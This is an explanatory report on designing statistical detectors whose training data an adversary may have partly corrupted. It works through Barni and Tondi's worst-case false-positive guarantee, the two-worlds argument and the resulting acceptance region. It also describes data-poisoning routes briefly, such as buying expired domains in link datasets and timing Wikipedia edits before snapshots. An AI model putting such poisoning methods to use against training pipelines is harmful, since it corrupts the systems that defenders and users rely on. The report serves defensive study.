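# Worst-case design of detectors whose training data may be partly corrupted

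## How a detector learns from data that an adversary may have corrupted

A detector is a rule that decides whether a piece of data is normal. Banks use detectors to find fraud among card payments, and antivirus companies use them to find malware among program files. Statisticians treat detection as a test between two hypotheses. The first is that the data came from the normal source, a probability distribution X that produces the legitimate payments or files. The second is that the data came from an alternative source Y, whose output the detector should flag.

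The detector can mistakenly flag data from X, a false positive (type I error), or accept data from Y, a false negative (type II error). A stricter rule makes false negatives rarer but false positives more common, so someone has to decide how much of each to tolerate.

The Neyman-Pearson approach settles this by ranking the errors. The defender first fixes a limit φ, the false-positive target, and then looks for the rule with the fewest false negatives among those that respect it:

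$$\text{minimise } P_{\text{fn}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{fp}} \le \varphi .$$

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) traces the idea to papers by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson from 1928 and 1933, and gives 0.05 as the customary limit. The limit applies to only one of the two error probabilities. The other, the false-negative probability, can be large, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates on COMPAS, a data set of criminal-risk records. When Y is very close to X, the false-negative probability typically rises towards 1 − φ, the same as for a detector that ignores its input and flags a random share φ of everything.

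Malware scanning shows why a defender might still want the firm limit on false positives. Most files on most computers are harmless, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% means 5,000 wrongly flagged files in every million clean ones, including some that a computer needs to work. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tuned a malware detector for that rate, but it flagged 3.2% of the harmless files held out from training. Such a gap can arise without an adversary, because the limit is supposed to hold for the source and the defender measures only a sample. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that a detector whose measured error is at the limit is still likely to have a true error well above it.

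### How an adversary gets into the training set

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of legitimate program files, so a company's detector learns what is "normal" from a collection of them. In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, Barni and Tondi (2017) reduce this problem to a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender has a training sequence and a test sequence, and must decide whether the same source produced both. Anyone who can write to the training sequence can therefore shift what counts as normal.

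Attackers can often easily add to a detector's training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can submit files to the threat-intelligence platforms from which malware detectors learn. It also describes detectors for industrial control systems, which operators retrain on data from the running plant because the plant's behaviour drifts. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can get the detector to accept the later attack. Manual inspection is no longer much of a barrier for malware data because there are so many samples. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, and describe vendors moving from manual analysis to automatic collection and retraining.

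Some figures on the price and extent of data corruption come from the web-scale data sets that developers use for general AI models. These differ from a detector's training set, but they give a sense of what an outsider might be able to corrupt. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet written with US and foreign partners, describes data sets that consist of links to websites. Some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls the content behind the link. For one such data set, enough domains for an effective attack can cost as little as $60. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the edit before anyone reverts it. According to an analysis that the sheet cites, attackers could corrupt as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

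A percentage like that last one is what the corrupted fraction α measures: the share of the training set that the adversary controls. If the final set holds $m_1$ genuine samples and $m_2$ fake ones, then

$$\alpha = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}.$$

In Barni and Tondi's model, the defender knows the corrupted fraction α but not which samples are fake, because the attacker shuffles the training set before the defender receives it. Statisticians often use α for the false-positive limit, so this report uses φ for that limit instead. Other papers write the corrupted fraction as ε or η.

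### What the adversary may do with its share

Two adversaries with the same α can differ considerably in power. An additive adversary inserts fake samples and leaves the genuine ones alone. To reach a share α, it adds nα/(1 − α) fakes to n genuine samples (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021, *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*), so with 900 genuine samples and α = 0.1, it adds 100. A replacement adversary starts with 1,000 genuine samples and swaps 100 of its choice for fakes.

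Under both addition and replacement, the defender receives 900 genuine samples and 100 fakes. With addition, the 900 are still a fair draw from X, whereas with replacement the adversary sees 1,000 genuine samples and chooses which 100 to replace. Suppose 5% of legitimate files are of some unusual kind, which makes 50 in the original 1,000. Replacement can remove all 50, leaving no sign in the training set that such files exist, while addition can only dilute them from 5% of the set to 4.5%.

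*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the tester knows both sources and the adversary corrupts the tested samples. It compares how many samples the tester needs under addition and under general contamination, which can remove probability as well as add it. General contamination at level α requires no more samples than addition at level 2α, up to a constant factor, and the 2 cannot be lowered in general. The result is not proved for corrupted training data, but it suggests that letting the adversary replace training samples, rather than only add them, helps it roughly as much as doubling α.

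*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) distinguishes an adaptive adversary, who sees the clean samples before deciding what to corrupt, from an oblivious one, who must decide without seeing them. Blanc and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a rule that accepts a long run of fair coin flips when the number of heads is an exact multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can barely change how often the rule accepts, but an adaptive one can always make it accept or reject by altering a few flips.

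An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it, whereas an oblivious one must choose its corruptions in advance. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a defender with a procedure that works against the oblivious adversary can also withstand the adaptive one. The defender collects a much larger sample, lets the adversary corrupt it, and runs the original procedure on a random subsample. If the original procedure needed $n$ samples, the larger sample needs up to the order of $n^4$, with a further factor that grows slowly with the number of possible values. If the number of possible values is infinite, the equivalence can fail. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, built a family of distributions that can be learned when the adversary fixes its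 additions in advance but not when it sees the sample first, though they call their example somewhat contrived.

Barni and Tondi give their attacker the stronger position, in which it sees the clean training sequence before choosing the fakes. Their sources emit symbols from a finite alphabet, so Blanc and Valiant's result applies in principle. But that result requires extra data, which is limited in Barni and Tondi's setting because the training sequence grows only in proportion to the test sequence.

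An adversary can also leave the training data alone and disguise the input that the detector will test, for example by padding a malicious file with harmless code. NIST calls corrupting the training data poisoning and disguising the test input evasion. Barni and Tondi's attacker does both. It first corrupts the training sequence, then alters a sequence from Y, within a limit on the average change per sample, until it resembles the corrupted training data.

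The two attacks bear on different errors. Evasion changes only data from Y, so it can produce false negatives and nothing else. Poisoning is already in place when the next input arrives, whichever source that input comes from, and so it can disturb the false-positive rate even if the attacker only cares about slipping past the detector. Some attackers want the false positives. NIST recounts an early attack by Nelson and colleagues on spam filters, in which training messages labelled as spam contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filters then began to block legitimate mail. (Spam filters of that type learn from examples of both classes, whereas Barni and Tondi's detector learns only from examples of X.)

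### Measuring the distance between sources

To say how much damage a given α can do, one needs a measure of how far apart two sources are. Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Lechner and colleagues also state the equivalent formula, half the L1 distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|.$$

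For example, one source might emit 70% ones and 30% zeros, and another 50% of each. The probability of a one differs by 0.2 between the two sources, and so does the probability of a zero. The TV distance is half the sum of these differences, which is 0.2. Any detector that sees a single symbol accepts the two sources at rates that differ by at most 0.2.

The TV distance is also the smallest fraction of symbols an adversary must replace to turn one empirical distribution into another. If 50 of 100 symbols are ones, an adversary who wants 70 ones must replace 20 zeros with ones, so α = 0.2, the TV distance. An adversary who can only add symbols must append about 67 ones to reach the same 70% share, and these make up 40% of the enlarged set.

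Counting symbols like this is enough for a whole class of detectors. The empirical distribution of a sequence is the list of shares in which each symbol occurs, so a ten-symbol sequence with seven ones has the empirical distribution (0.7 ones, 0.3 zeros), in whatever order they come. Information theorists call it the sequence's type. Barni and Tondi restrict their defender to the empirical distributions of the test and training sequences. For sources without memory, which emit each symbol independently of the last, the order carries no information anyway. Addition then becomes a weighted average:

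$$P_{\text{training}}=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{genuine}}+\alpha\,P_{\text{fake}}.$$

If the genuine samples are 70% ones, the fakes are all zeros and α = 0.1, the defender sees 63% ones.

TV describes what the adversary must change. For how fast evidence accumulates as a sequence gets longer, the usual measure is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Barni and Tondi take in bits:

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

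D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. The order of the arguments matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If P produces 70% ones and Q produces 50%, D(P‖Q) is about 0.119 bits and D(Q‖P) is about 0.126. If P can produce a symbol that Q never does, D(P‖Q) is infinite, because seeing that symbol once rules Q out.

The divergence gives the rate at which misleading samples become rare. The probability that source Q emits n symbols with empirical distribution P is roughly $2^{-nD(P\|Q)}$. For example, a fair coin gives exactly 70 heads in 100 tosses with probability 0.000023, while the formula gives 0.00027, about twelve times too much. At 700 heads in 1,000 tosses the formula is off by a factor of about 36, but the probability itself is below $10^{-35}$, so for long sequences the exponent almost entirely determines how small the probability is.

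If the probability of an error after n samples is about $2^{-kn}$, the error exponent is k. With k = 0.1, the error probability is about one in a thousand after 100 samples and one in a million after 200. Barni and Tondi state the false-positive target in this form, requiring φ = $2^{-\lambda n}$ for some positive λ that the defender chooses, rather than a fixed percentage such as 5%. The target therefore tightens as the test sequence grows. Their results describe what happens as n goes to infinity, so a defender with a few hundred samples should read them with the coin example in mind.

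There are three broad views on what a defender should do about the corrupted share. Barni and Tondi require the false-positive limit to hold for every normal source and against every corruption that α allows. A defender could instead assume that the contamination is ordinary label noise. For that case, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, found that standard Neyman-Pearson classifiers with thresholds calibrated on the noisy data still keep type I error under its limit, but miss more of the cases they should detect. NIST and the NSA sheet focus on protecting the data before training, by tracing where they came from, controlling who can alter them, and removing suspicious samples.

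## The case for a false-positive guarantee that holds under every corruption

Barni and Tondi build their detector around an attacker who wants false negatives. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarial Binary Detection* (2021), they explain that this model is natural because in many applications a flag raises an alarm or keeps an unauthorised user out, which the attacker wants to prevent.

Such an attacker does not care about false positives, but its changes to the training set can still cause them. Suppose the normal source emits 70% ones, and a clean training sequence of 1,000 symbols has 700 ones. The attacker's data contain 50% ones. To make them look more normal, the attacker adds 200 zeros to the training set, which lowers its share of ones to 58% (700 of 1,200). If the defender treats all 1,200 symbols as clean and runs the standard test for a difference between two proportions with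 a 5% limit on false positives, the test will flag more than 99.9% of legitimate sequences of 1,000 symbols, because these still average 70% ones.

Barni and Tondi's answer is to put the corruption inside the limit. Their defender considers only detectors whose false-positive probability stays under the limit for every normal source and for everything the attacker might have done to the training set. Write Λ for a detector's acceptance region, and Q for a rule by which the attacker chooses its fakes after seeing the clean training sequence. The admissible detectors are then

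$$\mathcal{S}_D=\Bigl\{\Lambda:\ \max_{P_X}\,\max_{Q}\,P_{\text{fp}}\le 2^{-\lambda n}\Bigr\}.$$

The outer maximum is over every probability distribution on the alphabet, and the inner one is over every rule Q that the corrupted fraction α allows. The attacker's changes to the test sequence do not appear because they affect only data from Y. At least one detector always meets the guarantee, since a detector that flags nothing has no false positives. As in any Neyman-Pearson problem, the defender looks for the qualifying detector with the fewest false negatives.

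The outer maximum would be needed even without an adversary. *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Statistical Classification* (2018) analyses Gutman's test, which uses clean training data, and the limit on type I error still has to hold for all pairs of sources because the tester does not know which pair it faces. This demand is mild with clean data, since a long training sequence reveals the source. The inner maximum would also be harmless on its own, because a defender who already knew X could ignore the training set. Combining the two makes the problem difficult because the defender has to learn X from a training set that the attacker partly wrote.

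### Two worlds with the same training set

The example above, which we call world 1, has a counterpart, world 2, in which the normal source emits 50% ones and the attacker adds 200 ones.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ones from the normal source | 70% | 50% |
| Clean training samples | 700 ones, 300 zeros | 500 ones, 500 zeros |
| Fakes that the attacker adds | 200 zeros | 200 ones |
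| Training set that the defender receives | 700 ones, 500 zeros | 700 ones, 500 zeros |
| Test data with 50% ones | from the attacker | legitimate |

In both worlds α is 200/1,200, or 1/6. Suppose a test sequence arrives from a source with 50% ones. In world 2 the sequence is legitimate, so the detector must accept it, except with probability φ. In world 1 the sequence is the attacker's, but the detector has the same training set and test sequence as in world 2, so it is just as likely to accept it and let the attack succeed.

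A cleverer detector cannot get around this. Let $d$ be the probability that a detector flags, given a training set and a test sequence. For a deterministic detector $d$ is always 0 or 1, and for a randomised one it can lie anywhere between. The average of $d$ over the training sets and test sequences of world 2 is the false-positive probability there, so it is at most φ. If training sets and test sequences have the same distribution in world 1, the same average is the probability of catching the attacker. Hence

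$$P_{\text{fn}}(\text{world 1})=1-\mathbb{E}[d]=1-P_{\text{fp}}(\text{world 2})\ \ge\ 1-\varphi .$$

With φ = 5%, the defender misses at least 95% of these attacks, and with a stricter limit of φ = 0.1%, it misses at least 99.9%.

The bound also holds for detectors that use more than empirical distributions, because the attacker has shuffled the training symbols. It does not depend on the detector's computing power or the size of the training set. The attacker can produce the same match with a million clean samples and 200,000 fakes.

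The two training sets will not usually be identical, because a source with 70% ones rarely emits exactly 700 in 1,000. The bound is exact if each of the 1,200 training symbols is fake with probability 1/6, independently of the rest. Every symbol is then a one with probability 5/6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.583 in world 1, and 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 ≈ 0.583 in world 2. If the attacker always adds exactly 200 fakes, the number of ones averages 700 in both worlds but varies slightly more in world 2 (a standard deviation of 15.8 against 14.5). A detector can gain at most about four percentage points from that difference, so with φ = 5% it still misses at least about 91% of the attacks.

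The construction also works for distributions other than coin flips. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) contains a general lemma that if two distributions are at total variation distance α/(1 − α), an adversary with share α can make them indistinguishable by contaminating each with a suitable distribution. In the coin example, α is 1/6 and the distance is 0.2, which equals (1/6)/(5/6). The normal source in world 1 produces more ones than the one in world 2, so the attacker adds zeros in world 1 and ones in world 2. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses the same construction for estimation. If two contaminated distributions coincide, no number of samples is enough to identify the parameter behind them.

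Vallinayagam and colleagues study a tester that knows both sources but receives corrupted test samples. They call a problem degenerate when the corruption can make both sources produce the same distribution. They also allow randomised tests, but randomisation makes no difference in their setting either.

### The premises

The defender has to consider world 2 only because the 1,200 suspect samples are the only evidence available. Barni and Tondi's outer maximum covers every distribution on the alphabet, including many that a practitioner would dismiss at once. An engineer who knows from the physics of a sensor that it emits at least 60% ones can rule out world 2, and may then flag long sequences with 50% ones. A hundred trusted samples containing 70 ones would also practically rule it out, because a source with 50% ones produces 70 or more in 100 symbols with probability 0.00004.

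The worst-case argument therefore applies to defenders who lack such information. It does not show that every defender of a learned detector lacks it. For a defender who does, I can see no way around the argument, and neither a better algorithm nor more data of the same kind would help.

The argument also needs α to be a true upper bound on the corruption. It can exceed the actual amount, because an attacker who wants to corrupt less can make its surplus fakes imitate X. But suppose the defender wrongly believes that at most 100 of the 1,200 samples are fake. The normal source's share of ones would then appear to lie between 600/1,100 and 700/1,100, or roughly 55% to 64%, so the defender would consider it safe to flag long sequences with 50% ones. If there are really 200 fakes and this is world 2, the detector flags almost all legitimate data. The defender can't detect the error from the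 training set, since a clean source with 58% ones would also produce about 700 ones in 1,200 samples.

Vallinayagam and colleagues found a similarly abrupt failure in their own problem. For some pairs of sources, if a test is designed for slightly too little corruption, the sum of its two error probabilities tends to 1 as the sample grows, which is no better than ignoring the data. A guarantee "under every corruption" is therefore only as good as the defender's reasons for believing the assumed corruption level α, and those reasons have to come from outside the training set.

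The remaining question is why to cap false positives rather than misses. By the equation above, the miss rate in world 1 and the false-positive rate in world 2 add up to one for every detector, a symmetry that the Neyman-Pearson framing hides. A detector cannot tell the two worlds apart with or without a cap, and the cap only determines how the error is divided between them. A defender who instead capped the miss rate in world 1 at 5% would have to flag at least 95% of legitimate data in world 2, and one who flagged data by coin toss would have a rate of 50% for each error.

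Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, found a comparable result for attacks on test data. They solved one game in which the defender caps the false-positive rate and another in which it minimises a weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. The same pairs of sources were indistinguishable in both games.

One reason to cap false positives is volume, as with the malware scanner and its millions of clean files. A more principled reason is that the defender has examples of X and none of Y. A limit on misses that held for every possible Y would have to cover alternatives almost identical to X, and the only way to catch those is to flag nearly everything. A useful detector can, however, meet a limit on false positives for every possible X. Barni and Tondi show that the best rule under their constraint does not depend on Y. Capping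 misses may still be the better choice when a miss is a disaster, a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time, and the defender has a good idea of what attacks look like.

### Would a rational attacker produce world 2?

One objection to world 2 is that the attacker has no reason to corrupt anything there. The attacker is assumed to want false negatives. If its own data contain 50% ones, as in world 1, then in world 2 they already look exactly like legitimate data, and adding 200 ones only moves the benchmark away from them. A defender who trusts the attacker to be rational could rule out world 2, conclude that world 1 holds, and flag the sequence.

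But this assumes that the attackers in both worlds have the same data. If the attacker in world 2 instead has data with 70% ones, adding 200 ones makes sense, because it moves the benchmark from 50% to 58%, closer to the data it wants to get past the detector. World 2 is then world 1 with the two sources exchanged. Each attacker wants false negatives and adds fakes that help it get them.

The defender could use motive to tell the worlds apart only if it knew which attacker it faced, and the training set does not contain that information. The objection has some force when the defender does know Y, perhaps from a library of past attacks. Barni and Tondi formally give their defender that knowledge to define the game's payoff, but they do not use it to shorten the list of corruptions, which includes every strategy the attacker could carry out, even the pointless ones.

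Some attackers also aim to cause false alarms. Barni and Tondi give the example of a radar jammer who provokes them so that the other side wastes expensive countermeasures. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection* (2025) studies attacks on two detection methods with proven limits on the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are normal. The limits hold under benign conditions, and the paper measures how far an adversary can raise the rate above them.

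An attacker can benefit from being able to cause false positives even if it has no use for them. In the Neyman-Pearson game of Tondi and colleagues, the defender knows the normal source and may randomise. The attacker can alter test sequences from both sources, by up to Δ₀ per symbol for the normal source and Δ₁ for the alternative. The attacker is scored only on false negatives. The defender must keep false positives under the limit for every permitted alteration of normal data, so it widens the acceptance region in advance, which can increase false negatives. Altering normal data then has no effect on the attacker's score, so it may as well leave them alone.

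The widening still helps the attacker considerably. If the measure of distortion is a metric, the false-negative exponent is the same as if the attacker could not alter normal data but could alter its own by Δ₀ + Δ₁. With Δ₀ = 0.05 and Δ₁ = 0.10, the attacker's unused power to alter normal data helps it as much as raising the limit on changes to its own data from 0.10 to 0.15.

I read this result as supporting both sides. It answers the objection from motive, because the attacker's indifference to false alarms doesn't let the defender relax the precaution. But it also shows that guarding against the threat causes misses even if the attacker never carries it out, which supports the view that the worst-case design is too cautious.

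### What a defence based on motive would have to assume

A defender who wants to exploit the attacker's incentives has to specify them. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) does this for attacks on test data. The defender knows the distribution $p$ of normal data and, in the main version of the game, the probability that the sender is an attacker. The attacker picks a distribution $q$ from a known set, and its utility is the probability of escaping detection minus a known cost $c(q)$.

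The main result assumes that a single attack, $q^*$, has the lowest cost to the attacker, and that every available attack is closer to $q^*$ than to $p$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The defender's errors at equilibrium then shrink, as the sequence grows, at the same exponential rate as in an ordinary test of $p$ against $q^*$ alone.

Knowing the attacker's costs therefore helps the defender a great deal. When every attack has zero cost, the setting becomes the classical worst-case one, and the result no longer applies. Yasodharan and Loiseau think a defender can estimate the costs to some extent in applications such as image forensics, which seems fair. But their defender also knows $p$, which the defender in the two worlds is trying to find out.

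Tondi and colleagues find a milder version of the same dependence. With false positives capped, one rule is asymptotically best for the defender whatever the attacker does. With a weighted sum of errors, they derive the best rule by assuming that the attacker plays its optimal strategy, and the resulting equilibrium is weaker. They attribute the difference to the cap, which rules out many detectors before the game begins. The capped rule's robustness therefore comes partly from how admissible detectors are defined.

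A defender who is unsure of the attacker's aims can assign probabilities to them. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) reviews this option. Critics of game theory object to its common-knowledge assumption that players know each other's options and payoffs. Bayesian games relax this assumption by using prior distributions over types of opponent, but they become harder to solve as they become more realistic.

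With a corrupted training set, the prior would have to cover the normal source as well as the attacker. Suppose the defender assigns 99% probability to world 1 and 1% to world 2. The defender can then flag test sequences with 50% ones and accept those with 70%. For long sequences, the false-positive rate averaged over the two worlds is about 1%, within a 5% limit, and the detector catches the attacker in world 1. In world 2, however, it flags nearly all legitimate data. More training data will not correct this mistake, because the training data are equally probable in both worlds, so the defender's probability for world 2 is still 1% after 1,200 samples or a million.

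## The acceptance region that the guarantee forces

When nobody has touched the training set, the defender's problem has a known solution. Gutman's test, published in 1989, joins the test sequence, of $n$ symbols, to the clean training sequence, of $m$ symbols, and computes the empirical distribution of the result:

$$P_{\text{pool}}=\frac{n\,P_{\text{test}}+m\,P_{\text{train}}}{n+m}.$$

It then adds up how far each sequence lies from this pooled distribution, with the training sequence weighted by its relative length:

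$$h(P_{\text{test}},P_{\text{train}})=D(P_{\text{test}}\|P_{\text{pool}})+\frac{m}{n}\,D(P_{\text{train}}\|P_{\text{pool}}).$$

The detector accepts if h is at most λ and flags otherwise, where λ is the exponent in the false-positive target φ = $2^{-\lambda n}$. Barni and Tondi call h the generalised log-likelihood ratio. Others call it a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, because it is twice the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence when the sequences have equal length.

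The pooled distribution matters because it is the single source that best explains both sequences. For any candidate source P,

$$n\,D(P_{\text{test}}\|P)+m\,D(P_{\text{train}}\|P)=n\,h+(n+m)\,D(P_{\text{pool}}\|P).$$

The left side is the exponent of the probability that P produces both sets of symbol frequencies. The last term is zero when P is the pooled distribution and positive otherwise, so no source can produce the pair with probability above $2^{-nh}$. If h exceeds λ, even the source that best explains the pair produces it with probability below φ. *Sequential Classification with Empirically Observed Statistics* (2019) justifies h similarly, as the exponent obtained by calculating how fast the errors shrink, taking the two lengths into account.

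For example, suppose both sequences have 1,000 symbols, with 50% ones in the test sequence and 70% in the training sequence. The pool has 60% ones, the two divergences are 0.029 and 0.031 bits, and h is about 0.061. No source produces such a pair with probability above about $2^{-61}$.

A defender who knew that X emits 70% ones could use D(P_test‖P_X) instead, which is 0.126, about twice as much evidence from the same test sequence. Having to learn X from a sample therefore weakens the evidence even without poisoning. The loss shrinks as the training sequence gets longer, and with 10,000 training symbols h rises to 0.113. If the training sequence is very short compared with the test sequence, h is close to zero and the detector accepts everything. Barni and Tondi's *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013) considers an attacker who can alter test sequences but not training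 data. It proves that the attacker can pass off strictly more sources as normal when the defender has to learn X than when the defender knows it.

Gutman also proved that, for long sequences, any other rule whose false-positive rate falls at least as fast for every pair of sources has a false-negative rate at least as high as this test's.

### Discarding the suspected fakes

Now let the attacker add fakes until they make up a share α of the training set. If the fakes had the empirical distribution Q, the defender could subtract them and recover the genuine part:

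$$P_{\text{genuine}}=\frac{P_{\text{train}}-\alpha Q}{1-\alpha}.$$

The defender does not know Q, so Barni and Tondi's detector tries every possible one. It accepts if

$$\min_{Q}\;h\!\left(P_{\text{test}},\,\frac{P_{\text{train}}-\alpha Q}{1-\alpha}\right)\le\lambda-\delta_n .$$

In words, the defender tries every way of discarding a share α of the training set, and accepts the test sequence if any of the remainders fits it. The minimum covers only those Q that the training set could contain, since nobody can discard 300 zeros from a set that has 200. The training length in h is now the length of the remainder, $m_1=(1-\alpha)m$. The correction δₙ shrinks to zero as the sequences grow:

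$$\delta_n=\frac{|\mathcal X|\,\log_2\big[(n+1)(m_1+1)\big]}{n},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet.

In the earlier example, the defender has 1,200 training symbols, 700 of them ones, and a test sequence of 1,000 symbols, half of them ones. With no suspected fakes, h is 0.0110. If the defender suspects 60 fakes, the best fit comes from discarding 60 ones, which lowers h to 0.0058. If the defender suspects 200, discarding 200 ones leaves 500 ones and 500 zeros, the same proportions as in the test sequence, so h is 0.

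The samples the defender discards need not be fake. In world 1, the best fit comes from keeping all 200 of the attacker's zeros and discarding 200 ones that are genuine. The search therefore only tests whether some innocent history could have produced the data, without trying to clean the training set. World 2, in which the attacker added 200 ones to a balanced set, is one such innocent history.

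### Why the region keeps the promise and cannot be smaller

The first half of Barni and Tondi's Lemma 1 is that this detector asymptotically keeps false positives under the limit for every normal source and every choice of fakes.

Suppose the test sequence is legitimate. The distribution of the attacker's fake samples is always one of the Q that the defender tries, and discarding those samples leaves exactly the genuine ones. If the genuine samples fit the test sequence, the detector accepts, so a false positive can occur only when h between the two is above the threshold. The attacker cannot influence that event because both sequences come directly from X.

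It remains to bound the event's probability. Each pair of empirical distributions with h above λ − δₙ has a probability below $2^{-n(\lambda-\delta_n)}$. There are many such pairs, but their number grows only polynomially: at most $(n+1)^{|\mathcal X|}$ empirical distributions exist for the test sequence and $(m_1+1)^{|\mathcal X|}$ for the genuine samples. With binary data and 1,000 symbols in each, there are about a million pairs. With 10,000 symbols in each, there are about 100 million. Meanwhile, at λ = 0.1, the target falls from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-1000}$, so a factor of 100 million hardly matters. Adding up the pairs gives

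$$P_{\text{fp}}\le 2^{-n(\lambda-2\delta_n)},$$

and the exponent tends to λ as n grows. (Barni and Tondi's own proof sums over the corrupted training distributions instead, which gives a slightly larger correction that also vanishes.)

The second half of the lemma is that every other admissible detector accepts at least as much. Take a detector that flags some pair (P_test, P_train) inside the region. By the definition of the region, there is a Q whose removal leaves a remainder R that fits the test data. Now choose the normal source to be the pooled distribution of P_test and R, and let the attacker add fakes with distribution Q whenever the genuine samples have distribution R. That source produces a test sequence with distribution P_test and genuine samples with distribution R with a probability of at least

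$$\frac{2^{-n\,h(P_{\text{test}},R)}}{\big[(n+1)(m_1+1)\big]^{|\mathcal X|}}.$$

If h is below λ − δₙ, this is more than $2^{-\lambda n}$, since δₙ is the logarithm of the denominator divided by n. Each time it happens, the detector flags legitimate data, so its false-positive rate for this source and this attack is above φ and the detector is not admissible. This generalizes the two-worlds argument by showing that the detector has to accept the data if an innocent history of the data is probable enough.

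The region is thus conservative, since it accepts any pair that some remainder could explain, but no detector can give the same guarantee with a smaller region. At a finite length this is true only up to the correction δₙ. Every admissible detector accepts all pairs with a minimum below λ − δₙ, and a defender can stay strictly under φ with a threshold of λ + δₙ, so the best possible region lies between the two. For replacement, Barni and Tondi derive an analogous region, in which the defender also considers genuine samples that the attacker may have removed.

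### Why neither the alternative source nor the attack matters

In an ordinary Neyman-Pearson test, the best rule depends on Y. If false alarms are limited to 5%, flagging one set of outcomes leaves less of that limit for others, so the defender flags the outcomes that Y makes relatively most likely. An exponential target removes this tradeoff. The defender can flag every pair of frequencies whose probability stays below φ under every source and attack, because there are only polynomially many pairs and their total probability has about the same exponent as that of the most probable pair. Knowing Y would therefore not help the defender choose which pairs to flag.

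The best region doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy, for a related reason. It lies inside every other admissible region, so the others would also accept any corrupted test sequence and training set that it accepts. Its false-negative rate is therefore no higher than theirs, whatever Y is and however the attacker chooses the fakes and disguises the test sequence, which makes it a dominant strategy in game-theoretic terms.

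A dominant strategy makes the game easy to solve. One first deletes every strategy of the defender except the dominant one, because a rational defender would never play the others. What remains is an optimisation problem for the attacker, who chooses the fakes Q and the altered test sequence z to make

$$\min_{Q'}\;h\!\left(P_z,\;P_{\text{genuine}}+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}(Q-Q')\right)$$

as small as possible. Here Q′ is the distribution that the defender discards. In world 1, the genuine samples have 70% ones, Q is all zeros and Q′ is all ones, so the second argument has 0.7 − 0.2 = 50% ones. The attack data then fit without any disguise.

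A game is dominance solvable if it can be solved by deleting strategies in this way. Barni and Tondi consider such a solution stronger than a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, because players may have no reason to arrive at a particular Nash equilibrium. Here the defender does not need to believe that the attacker is rational, since rationality matters only for predicting what the attacker will do.

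The attacker's half of the problem is harder because the attacker has to corrupt the training set before knowing which sequence Y will produce. Barni and Tondi first solve an easier version in which the attacker sees that sequence in advance. They then show that this advantage disappears for long sequences, since an attacker who knows Y can predict the symbol frequencies well enough. The defender's region is the same in both versions.

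### The region for 700 ones in 1,200 samples

With a binary alphabet, the region is an interval. Suppose again that 700 of the 1,200 training symbols are ones, and let λ be close to zero, so the defender requires only that false positives shrink exponentially, however slowly. For long sequences, δₙ vanishes too. Since h is zero only when its two arguments are equal, the detector then accepts a share of ones only if it equals the share in some remainder.

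If the defender suspects k fakes, the remainder with the fewest ones comes from discarding k ones, and the remainder with the most comes from discarding k zeros. Their shares are

$$\frac{700-k}{1200-k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{700}{1200-k},$$

and mixtures of ones and zeros fill in the shares between them.

| Suspected fakes | α | Accepted shares of ones, λ near zero | Accepted shares with 1,000 test symbols and φ = 5% |
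|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.542 to 0.624 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.561 to 0.614 | 0.519 to 0.655 |
| 200 | 1/6 | 0.500 to 0.700 | 0.456 to 0.739 |

The last column is for a defender with a fixed 5% limit and a sequence of ordinary length. This defender runs the standard two-proportion test on the sequence against every remainder and accepts the sequence if it passes against any of them. As in the first half of Lemma 1, the genuine samples are one of the remainders, so the false-positive rate is at most that of the standard test on clean data, about 5%.

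Most of the widening in the first row comes from sampling error, which more data would reduce. In the third row, most of it comes from the suspected fakes and remains however long the sequences get. A defender who suspects 200 fakes accepts about 98% of the sequences from the attacker of world 1, whose data have 50% ones, while a defender who suspects only 60 would flag most of them.

With 200 suspected fakes, an attacker who wanted false alarms could also raise the false-positive rate to about 4.9%, just under the 5% limit. The attacker would compare the genuine samples with the true source, then add 200 zeros if the samples had too few ones or 200 ones if they had too many. This would put the edge of the interval on the side where a legitimate test sequence is most likely to cross it.

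### Where the result applies

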